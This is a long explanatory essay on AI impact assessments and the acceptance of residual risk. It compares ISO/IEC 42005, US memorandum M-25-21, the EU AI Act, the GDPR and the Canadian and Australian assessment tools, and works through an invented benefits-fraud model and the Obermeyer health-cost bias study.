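# Impact assessments for AI systems and the acceptance of residual risk

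## What an impact assessment does and what residual risk is

An AI impact assessment is a "formal, documented process" in which an organisation considers the impacts of AI on individuals, groups and societies (ISO, 2025). This definition comes from ISO/IEC 42005, the main international guidance, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in May 2025. An organisation carries out the assessment before it puts an AI system to use and updates the assessment while the system runs. The impacts can be good or bad. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) sorts the content of an assessment into benefits, risks and mitigations, where a mitigation is anything that reduces a risk.

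Safeguards rarely eliminate a risk entirely. The chance of harm that remains is the residual risk, and an organisation that goes ahead accepts it whether or not anyone writes it down. Much of the point of an impact assessment is to describe this risk accurately and put it in front of a named person who can refuse to accept it.

### Origins

Impact assessments grew out of the environmental impact statements that the United States began requiring for major projects in 1970. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, recounts how the people affected by such projects grew cynical about the statements, because developers could gloss over problems and still win approval where the law required only a statement. Environmental impact *assessment* was meant to fix this by adding advance publication, public consultation and review, and the statement became the final document of that process.

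Impact assessment was next applied to privacy. In 1977 a US study commission complained that the law offered no means of deciding whether a particular record-keeping system "should exist at all". By the mid-1990s, Clarke reports, privacy commissioners in Canada, New Zealand and Australia were working on privacy impact assessment systematically, and the method matured over the following decade. Clarke suggests it may have spread because the public pushed back against intrusive organisations, or because managers noticed that people avoid systems they distrust and began to treat privacy as a business risk. The second motive is still easy to find. For example, CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's guide to the AI standard, recommends following international best practice as a way to stand out in client pitches.

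Algorithmic impact assessments date from about 2018. Andrew Selbst had already proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing when Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drew up a full scheme for public agencies. An agency would assess its own system, give notice before acquiring it, take public comments, let outside researchers examine it, and give affected people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. Reisman and colleagues pointed out that Europe's data protection impact assessments had no built-in outside review and were not made public. Canada soon began to require its agencies to complete a checklist-style assessment, as *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* records, and in 2019 members of the US Congress proposed a bill to require assessments from companies with many users.

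*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from the environmental precedent that how a regime structures accountability between the parties matters more than what it requires the document to contain. The 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42005, is strong on content but weaker on accountability than the 2018 scheme. Because it is voluntary guidance, it cannot give anyone outside the organisation a right to comment or object.

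### A benefits office, and the terms

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 40,000 applications a year, 800 of which contain serious false claims. The office buys a model from a software company to pick applications for investigation. The model flags 1,600 a year, and a caseworker checks each one and may suspend payment.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious false claim | 480 | 320 | 800 |
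| Honest application | 1,120 | 38,080 | 39,200 |
| Total | 1,600 | 38,400 | 40,000 |

The 1,120 honest applications that the model marks for investigation are false flags. Seven flags in ten are of this kind.

A false flag is a *hazard*, a possible source of harm. Nobody has lost anything yet when a file is added to a caseworker's list. The *harm* is the suspended payment and whatever follows from it, such as missed rent. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment in a similar way. Assessors first identify the hazards, then analyse how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. Likelihood and severity together make up *risk*. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability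 and the size of its consequences.

A *control* is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as the caseworker's check. *Inherent risk* is the risk before controls are taken into account, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains with them in place. lmodel's *Class*, an online data model of the NIST framework, gives two reasons for documenting residual risk: doing so makes the provider think about the risks of deployment, and it warns users about possible negative impacts.

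How much of this can a reviewer learn from the model alone? Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, offers a formula that answers the question. Take one application as the unit. Let F be a false flag, H the event that an honest claimant loses money because of it, and S the size of the loss, say in weeks without payment. Then

expected loss per application = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

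where P(H | F) is the probability of a wrongful suspension given a false flag, and E[S | H, F] is the average loss when that happens. Tests of the model supply P(F), which is 1,120 ÷ 40,000, or 0.028. They supply nothing else. P(H | F) depends on the caseworkers, and the average loss depends on how quickly the office puts a mistake right.

If q is P(H | F), then 1,120 × q honest people lose money in a year. That number is 0 if the caseworkers catch every false flag (q = 0) and 1,120 if they suspend payment on every flag they see (q = 1). The model is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who knew everything about it still couldn't tell whether the office harms no honest claimants or more than a thousand. The harm occurs when caseworkers suspend payments, and the model isn't used in that step.

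Srivastava acknowledges not having tested whether the method improves anyone's decisions. The formula doesn't need that sort of test because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but it applies only to losses with a measurable size and to harm that starts with a failure. Harm can also come from a system that works as intended. Suppose the model correctly flags a false claim, the caseworker correctly suspends the payment, and a child in the household goes hungry. An assessment limited to errors would miss this harm.

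The formula also shows how much the caseworkers' check reduces the risk. Without the check, every flag would stop a payment, and the inherent risk would be 1,120 wrongful suspensions a year. With it, the residual risk is 1,120 × q. The reduction depends entirely on q, which nobody has measured yet. This is a good reason for two of Srivastava's rules: assessors should classify a consequence by its inherent seriousness, ignoring the controls, and they should credit a control only after evidence shows that it works under realistic failure. Otherwise an office could cite an untested check as a reason not to investigate further.

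The assessment should therefore cover the *configured system*, which is the model with its prompts, data, tools, permissions, controls and conditions of use. In the benefits office, this includes the caseworkers, the time they have for each file and the rule on when they may suspend a payment.

### Who does what

The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, here the software company. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the benefits office. A *reviewer* is someone who did not build the system and examines the assessment for gaps. The *accepting official* is the named person who signs for the residual risk. In Srivastava's scheme, that signature is conditional and covers one configured system for a limited period.

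The provider and the deployer each hold part of the evidence. The software company knows what data it trained the model on, and the benefits office knows how long a suspension lasts. In a recruitment case, *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) maps the provider's AI tool and the deployer's existing hiring process separately, then combines the two maps to check whether they fit together. The same order seems right for the benefits office, where a sound model might not fit the caseworkers' routine.

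The list of roles leaves out claimants, who don't build, buy or operate the system but bear the losses. NIST warns that the communities a system may harm are not always its direct users, so a deployer that consults only its users would hear from caseworkers but not from claimants.

### How it differs from risk management and from audit

In enterprise risk management, an organisation looks for what could hurt it, such as fines, losses and bad press, whereas an impact assessment covers what could hurt other people. The two can rank the same facts in opposite orders. The 320 false claims that the model misses cost the office money, so they go into its risk register. The 1,120 false flags take up some caseworker time but otherwise have little effect on the office, unless a court or a newspaper takes an interest. Clarke likewise separates privacy impact assessment from internal risk assessment,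 because the former considers the interests of the people affected. The two are still connected. In the published standard's introduction, ISO describes organisations using what they learn about impacts on people in their overall risk assessment.

An impact assessment differs from an audit, which is a check against a stated standard. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains the difference using two ISO standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages all its AI work, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets its requirements. ISO/IEC 42005 is a method for working out how one system affects people, and nobody can be certified against it. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), an organisation following 42001 must do an impact assessment for systems with high potential impact, as well as a risk assessment.

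An auditor can check that an impact assessment took place and grade it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains a rubric for this. The lowest grade goes to a team that has not considered who benefits and who suffers, and the highest to one that has evaluated "all the potential impacts". A team would probably struggle to prove that it had evaluated them all. A system can pass an audit and still do a good deal of harm. For example, an auditor might confirm that a caseworker opened all 1,600 flagged files, as the office's procedure requires, without learning how many honest claimants lost a payment.

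### The steps in ISO/IEC 42005

The standard sets out the process in eleven steps. The final draft, which ISO (2025) circulated that January, details the early steps. The law firm CMS describes the later ones, though it often writes "must" where the standard has "should". The right-hand column gives imagined examples from the benefits office's own files.

| Step | What goes in | Record that comes out |
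| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Documenting the process | Guidance, templates, training cases | A written procedure |
| 2. Integration with other processes | Existing privacy, human rights and risk assessments | A note on which assessment feeds which |
| 3. Timing | Legal duties, level of risk, stage of development | A schedule, and a list of changes that reopen the assessment |
| 4. Scope | The system's boundary, the organisation's role, foreseeable impacts | A statement that the assessment covers model, check and suspension |
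| 5. Responsibilities | Competence, access to information | Names against tasks |
| 6. Thresholds | Law, ethics, stakeholders' expectations, state of the art | Criteria for sensitive and restricted uses, with a route for escalation |
| 7. Performing the assessment | Facts about the system, its setting and the people it affects | The completed assessment |
| 8. Analysing the results | Size and likelihood of each impact | A ranked list of harms and benefits |
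| 9. Recording and reporting | Findings, uncertainties, planned measures | A report to management, perhaps a public version |
| 10. Approval | The report and the rules on sign-off | A signed decision |
| 11. Monitoring and review | Experience in use, changes to the system or the law | Dated updates |

Six of the eleven steps come before anyone examines a particular impact, and much can go wrong in them. One of these steps, timing, includes triage, in which an organisation runs a brief version of the assessment to decide whether a system needs the full one. If an organisation reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems, ISO advises it to write down what counts as high-risk. ISO also advises reassessing a system before a triggering change takes effect. For example, the benefits office would reopen the assessment before connecting a new source of data to the model.

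Scope needs particular attention because the draft lets an organisation assess either an entire system or a single component. An office that assessed only the model could follow all the remaining steps and never examine how the caseworker uses it.

Thresholds depend on two definitions. A *restricted use* is one constrained by laws, organisational policies or contracts. A *sensitive use* is one that can have a significant adverse impact on people, as stopping someone's benefits surely can.

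The seventh step produces the main document, and the standard devotes a separate clause to its contents. The assessors describe the system, its purpose and its intended and unintended uses. They record where the data came from and how good it is, which algorithms and models the system contains, and where and in which languages it will operate. They list the people it affects directly and others with an interest. They then set out the benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures for dealing with them. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, identifies much the same topics as the core of the standard.

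At the approval step, the accepting official receives all this and decides whether to approve. CMS reads the standard as calling for a rule on who signs and when the organisation needs outside validation. The organisation sets its own thresholds at step six, so ISO/IEC 42005 does not give the benefits office a number of wrongful suspensions at which its official must refuse. Any such limit has to come from the law or from the office's own judgement of what is tolerable.

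## What laws and standards require, and who signs

Laws rarely set a numerical limit on acceptable residual risk. Governments that require impact assessments mostly specify which systems need one, what it must contain, who reads it and who decides whether to go ahead, but they differ on that last point. A US federal agency must have one person sign for the residual risk, while the EU AI Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable but does not name anyone who must accept it.

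### The US federal memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out the most complete process from assessment to signature. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it to federal agencies as memorandum M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human checks its output.

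If the benefits office were a federal agency, it would have to presume that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including detecting attempted fraud against government services. The office could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the caseworker's judgement, not the flag, is the principal basis for a suspension. This argument has some merit, but the flag is the only reason the caseworker opened the file, and an investigation is itself an action with consequences for the claimant. An official who made this argument would have to submit it in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it, and the agency would have to publish a summary of its reasons.

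For a high-impact use, the agency completes an impact assessment before deployment. It has seven required contents:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model, including what the data contain about legally protected groups
- the potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations
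- a schedule for reassessment, and a procedure for significant modifications
- direct costs and any expected savings
- the results of an independent review
- the signature of the person accepting the risk

The comparison with the existing process matters because a model with 1,120 false flags a year could be an improvement if caseworkers used to pick files by hunch and wrongly suspended more people. Vought also asks for the impacts of *not* using the AI, which most of the other regimes leave out.

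The independent reviewer works inside the agency, has had no part in developing the system, and looks for concerns and gaps. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and give them to the accepting official when the decision is made. In the benefits office, a reviewer might write that nobody has measured q, the share of false flags that end in a wrongful suspension. The reviewer has no veto, so the official could read this and sign anyway, but would then find it hard to plead ignorance later.

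Vought tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose whoever is accountable for the mission outcome of the use. Here that is probably the head of fraud investigations. There is good reason to choose this person, because they know the work and can change it. But they also get the credit for the 480 false claims the model finds, and may have no target for how many honest claimants lose money. The main check on their decision is the reviewer's comments, which are advisory.

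If nobody will sign, the assessment lacks one of its seven required parts, so the agency is out of compliance and must safely discontinue the AI function. The agency must also discontinue the function if proper mitigation is impossible. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place.

One of the two ways around the minimum practices is a waiver. The chief AI officer can grant one for a specific system after finding in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. The chief AI officer cannot delegate this power, although lower-ranking officials can accept ordinary risks. The chief AI officer must also report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

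The other is a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, individuals can opt in and out "when possible", and the minimum practices are applied "where practicable". Those qualifications leave a good deal of discretion. A six-month pilot on a tenth of the benefits office's applications would produce about 56 false flags, and an investigator is unlikely to let applicants opt out of fraud detection.

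The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. It also creates no rights for the public, so people cannot rely on it to sue over a missing signature.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider's measures must be such that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". That sentence does not name who judges, but it is presumably the provider, since the duty is the provider's. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set beforehand.

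Few outsiders check this judgement before a sale. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, and a model that picks applications for investigation would probably fall under it. The software company would then check its own work and sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. The signatory vouches for conformity, but no named person accepts the risk to claimants. A provider can also argue that its system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but it has to document its reasoning and show it to national authorities on request.

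Article 27 separately requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but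 it must update the assessment when any element goes out of date.

Article 27 does not require the deployer to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. It requires no internal reviewer or signature, and the authority receives a notification but does not have to approve it. In the benefits case, the software company must judge the residual risk without being able to observe q, which depends on the caseworkers. The office could measure q, but Article 27 does not require it to judge the result. Article 9 helps a little by making the provider consider the training and experience to be expected of the deployer's staff. But it limits the provider's duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, and it is not clear that these include the risk from giving caseworkers four minutes per file.

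*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The 2026 amendment changed two paragraphs of Article 27 but did little about either problem. A deployer that has already covered a point in its data protection assessment may now cross-refer to that document or copy the relevant parts, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, must offer a questionnaire that makes this easy. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the survival of the fundamental rights assessment under pressure to weaken or remove it, but warns that cross-referencing could narrow it to data protection. The worry seems reasonable, since an office could have sound rules for storing claimants' records and still leave a family without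 rent money for six weeks.

The official template is still a draft. The AI Office published it on 16 November 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. The template follows the structure of Article 27, and deployers will have to use it once it is final. The Commission is also recruiting deployers to try it on their own systems, so the questions could still change.

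The amendment also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 27, which had been due in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Legislators gave late standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Complying with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, but no published standard yet gives providers that presumption for Article 9.

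The Act will apply to systems already in use before the main date only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits office starts using its model in November 2027 and the design stays the same, the model could run for about 32 months after the main date before these duties apply. At the current rate, it would produce nearly 3,000 false flags in that time.

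### Data protection law

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place, so a deployer may owe both assessments. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the *controller*, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, to carry out a data protection impact assessment when the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. One listed trigger is extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the benefits office would almost certainly need one.

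The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures for dealing with those risks. The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". Practitioners have begun to merge this assessment with the one in the AI Act. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, starts with separate checks of whether the law requires each assessment.

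Article 36 of the GDPR goes further than any other regime here by requiring the controller to consult the data protection regulator before processing starts if a high risk remains. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond, which it can extend by six, and can give written advice or use its other powers, including banning the processing. So the controller cannot simply accept a high residual risk on its own authority.

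Article 36 is awkwardly worded, though. It refers to processing that would result in a high risk "in the absence of measures" by the controller, which sounds like inherent risk. The regulation's preamble refers to a high risk that the controller cannot mitigate by appropriate measures, and European regulators have read the duty as applying to residual risk. On the first reading, the benefits office would consult the regulator because 1,120 people a year could lose money without the caseworkers' check. On the second, it would consult only if it concluded that the risk stayed high with the check in place. The regulator's strong power at the end of the process would then depend on an honest rating by the party that wants to go ahead. An office that has never measured q can persuade itself that the check works and never tell the regulator about the system.

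### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. The score, as a percentage of 169, places the project in one of four levels, from level I (up to 25%) to level IV (above 75%). The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

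The tool deducts 15% from the raw risk score only if a project has at least 80% of the available mitigation points. For example, a project with a raw score of 95 (56%) is in level III and stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd point takes it over the threshold, which reduces its score to 80.75 (48%) and puts it in level II. After that, only a new assessment with updated information can lower the level; carrying out the safeguards that the level requires does not. This is sensible, because otherwise a department could adopt the safeguards for level III, drop to level II and then argue that it no longer needed them.

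The rule for missing information is less sensible. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it rewards not knowing. An office that had never checked how long a wrongful suspension lasts would get a lower risk score than one that had checked and found that it lasts months.

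The department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and publishes the final version. The tool gives no separate rating for residual risk. The rules on peer review and approval come from the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the original 2019 version, the department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, had to approve level III systems. Level IV systems, which scored higher, needed approval from outside the department, by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

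### Australia's two ratings

Australia's federal agencies rate a system twice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires them to assess any use covered by the government's AI policy, starting at the design stage and finishing before deployment. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses. A use is covered if, for example, it could cause more than insignificant harm, will materially influence administrative decisions about people, or relies on personal data. The benefits model meets all three conditions.

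The assessing officer first combines likelihood and consequence to rate inherent risk in eight categories, including discrimination, privacy and harm to individuals. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. If every rating is low, the approving officer can endorse the use without a full assessment. Otherwise the officer completes a full assessment, reduces the system's scope until the risks are low, or declines the risk and drops the project, an option listed explicitly in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). After a full assessment, the officer lists the medium and high risks with their controls and chooses an overall residual rating.

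The heavier duties depend on the inherent risk rating, so good controls do not excuse an agency from them. For a high-risk use, the agency must report the reasons, mitigations and residual risks to its accountable official, put the use under a board or senior executive, report it to the Digital Transformation Agency on deployment and review it at least every 12 months. The guidance does not set a residual rating at which the board must refuse the use, so the agency decides.

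Whether the use is rated high can then depend on how the agency defines inherent risk. Australia defines it as the risk after "existing baseline or standard controls" but before any new ones. Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office had always checked files before suspending payments, long before the office bought the model. The office could treat the check as a baseline control, which would make the inherent risk 1,120 × q wrongful suspensions a year instead of 1,120. If it guesses that q is 0.1, the figure is 112, and the use may not be rated high or go to the board. The guidance offers some protection by telling officers to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. This is better than Canada's rule for unknown risks, which does the reverse.

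### Colorado, California and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required deployers of high-risk systems to complete impact assessments every year and after substantial modifications. Lawmakers later amended it to postpone its start from February to June 2026, so deployers there should check the text in force rather than rely on the 2024 version.

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses to assess risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring or lending. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way, and an executive must later attest to the regulator that the assessments were done. The rules apply only to businesses, so they don't cover a public benefits office. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, only requires companies that offer high-impact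 AI to make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Public bodies are to give priority to products that have been assessed.

### The main regimes side by side

| Regime | What triggers it | Who reviews | Who accepts the residual risk | If the risk is too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for a significant decision | An agency employee outside the development work | A named official, who signs | The agency stops using the AI |
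| EU AI Act, Article 9 | A high-risk system | Usually the provider itself | The provider, with no named person | The provider has not met Article 9 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | First use by public bodies and certain others | Nobody before use; the authority receives the results | Nobody | No rule in the article |
| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | Processing likely to pose a high risk | The data protection officer advises | The controller, unless the risk stays high | The regulator must hear first and can ban the processing |
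| Canada | An automated administrative decision | Peer reviewers at higher levels | The department; at the top levels in 2019, its deputy head or the Treasury Board | A higher level brings more safeguards and approval |
| Australia | Possible harm, influence on decisions or personal data | An approving officer; a board or executive if inherent risk is high | The agency | The agency can decline to proceed |

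### Independence and access to evidence

"Independent" has several meanings in these regimes. Under M-25-21 it means only that the reviewer did not help develop the system. The reviewer may still report to the person who signs, and if the agency bought its model, nearly everyone on its staff qualifies. The GDPR gives the data protection officer stronger protection. A controller may not instruct the officer on how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it, and the officer may not hold other duties that conflict with the role. Outside reviewers are further removed from the organisation. Canada's 2019 directive allowed peer reviewers from universities, other governments and non-governmental organisations, but also from a vendor under contract, who might hope for more work.

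The Australian guidance sets no comparable test. The assessing officer can come from the business area that will use the system, expert consultation is optional, and the guidance advises spreading roles among several officers only "where feasible". In the EU, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can request documents about a system. Since the 2026 amendment, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which can obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. They can still ask the provider or deployer directly where other laws give them that power.

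An independent reviewer can do little without evidence, and the legal rights to it are weaker than one might expect. Vought gives the internal reviewer no express right to documents from a vendor. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must test the system by sending it queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test cases and getting back the results. The second method leaves the vendor to run the test of its own system. Vought separately advises agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained on the test data, so the benefits office would do well to withhold some files from the vendor and run those itself.

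In the EU, the provider writes full technical documentation for national authorities and outside assessment bodies, while an ordinary deployer gets the instructions for use. The 2026 amendment gives stronger rights to a company that becomes a provider by turning someone else's system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must give that company the necessary technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The benefits office, which buys a finished fraud model, seems to have a weaker right to test the model's internals than a firm that builds one from a general-purpose system.

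The contract therefore matters more than the statute for most deployers. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies establish how the supplier evaluated the model and on what test data, how it handles new versions, which records it will provide, and what the agency can do if the system malfunctions. The benefits office should settle these points before it buys, because afterwards the software company is free to refuse its reviewer's request for the test results.

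## What the system is built to do

Even if the software company hands over its test results, the reviewer can't interpret them without knowing which decision the model informs, what it predicts, what happens after a prediction, what the system may do without anyone's approval, and what the office would do if it had no model.

In practice, the model helps determine which files a caseworker opens, though the sales brochure might say that it detects fraud. Suspending a payment is a separate decision. A score that is enough reason to spend a few minutes reading a file may not be enough reason to stop money that someone needs for rent.

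A flag is supposed only to add a file to a list. The reviewer should confirm this with whoever runs the payment system. If the office held back payments while flagged files waited in the queue, all 1,120 honest claimants would go without money for a while, and the caseworker's check would come too late to prevent that harm.

The model's value also depends on the alternative. Two applications in a hundred contain a serious false claim, so 1,600 files picked at random would include about 32 such applications. The model finds 480, fifteen times as many. But random selection is a weak baseline. A simple comparison of declared earnings with payroll records might find most of the same false claims and would be easier to explain to a claimant. The reviewer should ask whether anyone has tried this comparison.

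Under the AI Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider designs it for. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the Act also requires an estimate of the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Most such misuse would be ordinary office behaviour. The housing department might ask for the list of flagged names, or a manager might set a weekly target for suspensions. Caseworkers might start to treat unflagged files as cleared, although 320 unflagged files contain false claims. The assessment should name such uses and record what prevents each one.

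### Choosing what to predict

The office wants to find serious false claims, but its database has no column for them. The software company therefore has to train the model to predict something the office did record, which is called the model's *target*. Suppose the company chose whether the office later recovered money from the claimant. The office also recovers money from people who made an honest mistake on the form, so this target, though convenient and seemingly close, doesn't separate those people from the ones who made serious false claims.

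Suppose the office recovers money from all 480 false claimants whom the model flags, and also from 400 of the 1,120 honest claimants it flags. Measured against its own target, the model is right about 880 of 1,600 flags, or 55%. Measured against what the office wants to find, it is right about 480, or 30%. The software company could report the 55% figure in good faith. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes the general point that predicting a recorded target well does not establish that the target represents the right thing.

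The best-documented example is a commercial tool used in American health care to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next.

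The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually, they had the tool's inputs, target and scores as well as the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered them for it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Measures of blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%.

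As a predictor of cost, the tool worked about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. If R is the score, then

E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, White], but E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, White]

where E is the average. Both can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers put this down to obstacles such as transport and work, and to distrust and unequal treatment in the health system.

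They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table gives the results for the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

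Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost reduced the costs captured by about a quarter and nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Doctors' discretion made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This was a trial on existing data, so it doesn't show how many more sick patients got help.

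Cost was an understandable choice of target. The programme existed partly to save money, and the actuarial profession's own comparison of such tools measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If anything, this suggests that the study understated the gap.

A later paper, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argues that the tool would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the tool predicted it well. That seems right for a check against cost alone. But Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem with fairly ordinary comparisons once they had medical records, so whether a reviewer can catch such a problem depends largely on access to a second measure.

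*RISED* (2026), a method for evaluating medical AI before deployment, sets three conditions for such a measure. It must not derive from the training target or the data behind that target, a clinician must be able to justify it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's pipeline. The benefits office could meet the equivalent conditions by having experienced investigators judge a sample of files without seeing the model's flags or the record of recoveries. If the model passes against one measure and fails against another, *RISED* tells assessors to obtain a better measure, but the split result does not automatically stop deployment.

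Until the office has one, it can at least test its assumptions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a result holds under different plausible links between the real target and its stand-in. If between a tenth and a half of the 880 flags that led to a recovery involved honest mistakes, the model would be right about 440 to 792 flags, or 28% to 50% of all flags. That range is too wide for the office to quote 55% to anyone.

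Inputs can mislead in a similar way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to stroke, but both are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. In the benefits office, if the system counts past calls to the helpline, a claimant might get a higher score just because they found the form confusing.

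### Searching for hazards

Even with a good target, the system can do harm in ways nobody has thought of yet. Safety engineers have systematic methods for finding such harms, and researchers have adapted two of these methods to AI.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) breaks a system into functions or steps and lists how each could fail. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Flagging an honest application might score 7 × 8 × 5 = 280. These numbers help an office decide what to fix first, but multiplying can rank a severe failure too low. A rare error that causes a family to lose its home could score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, below a frequent nuisance at 3 × 7 × 4 = 84.

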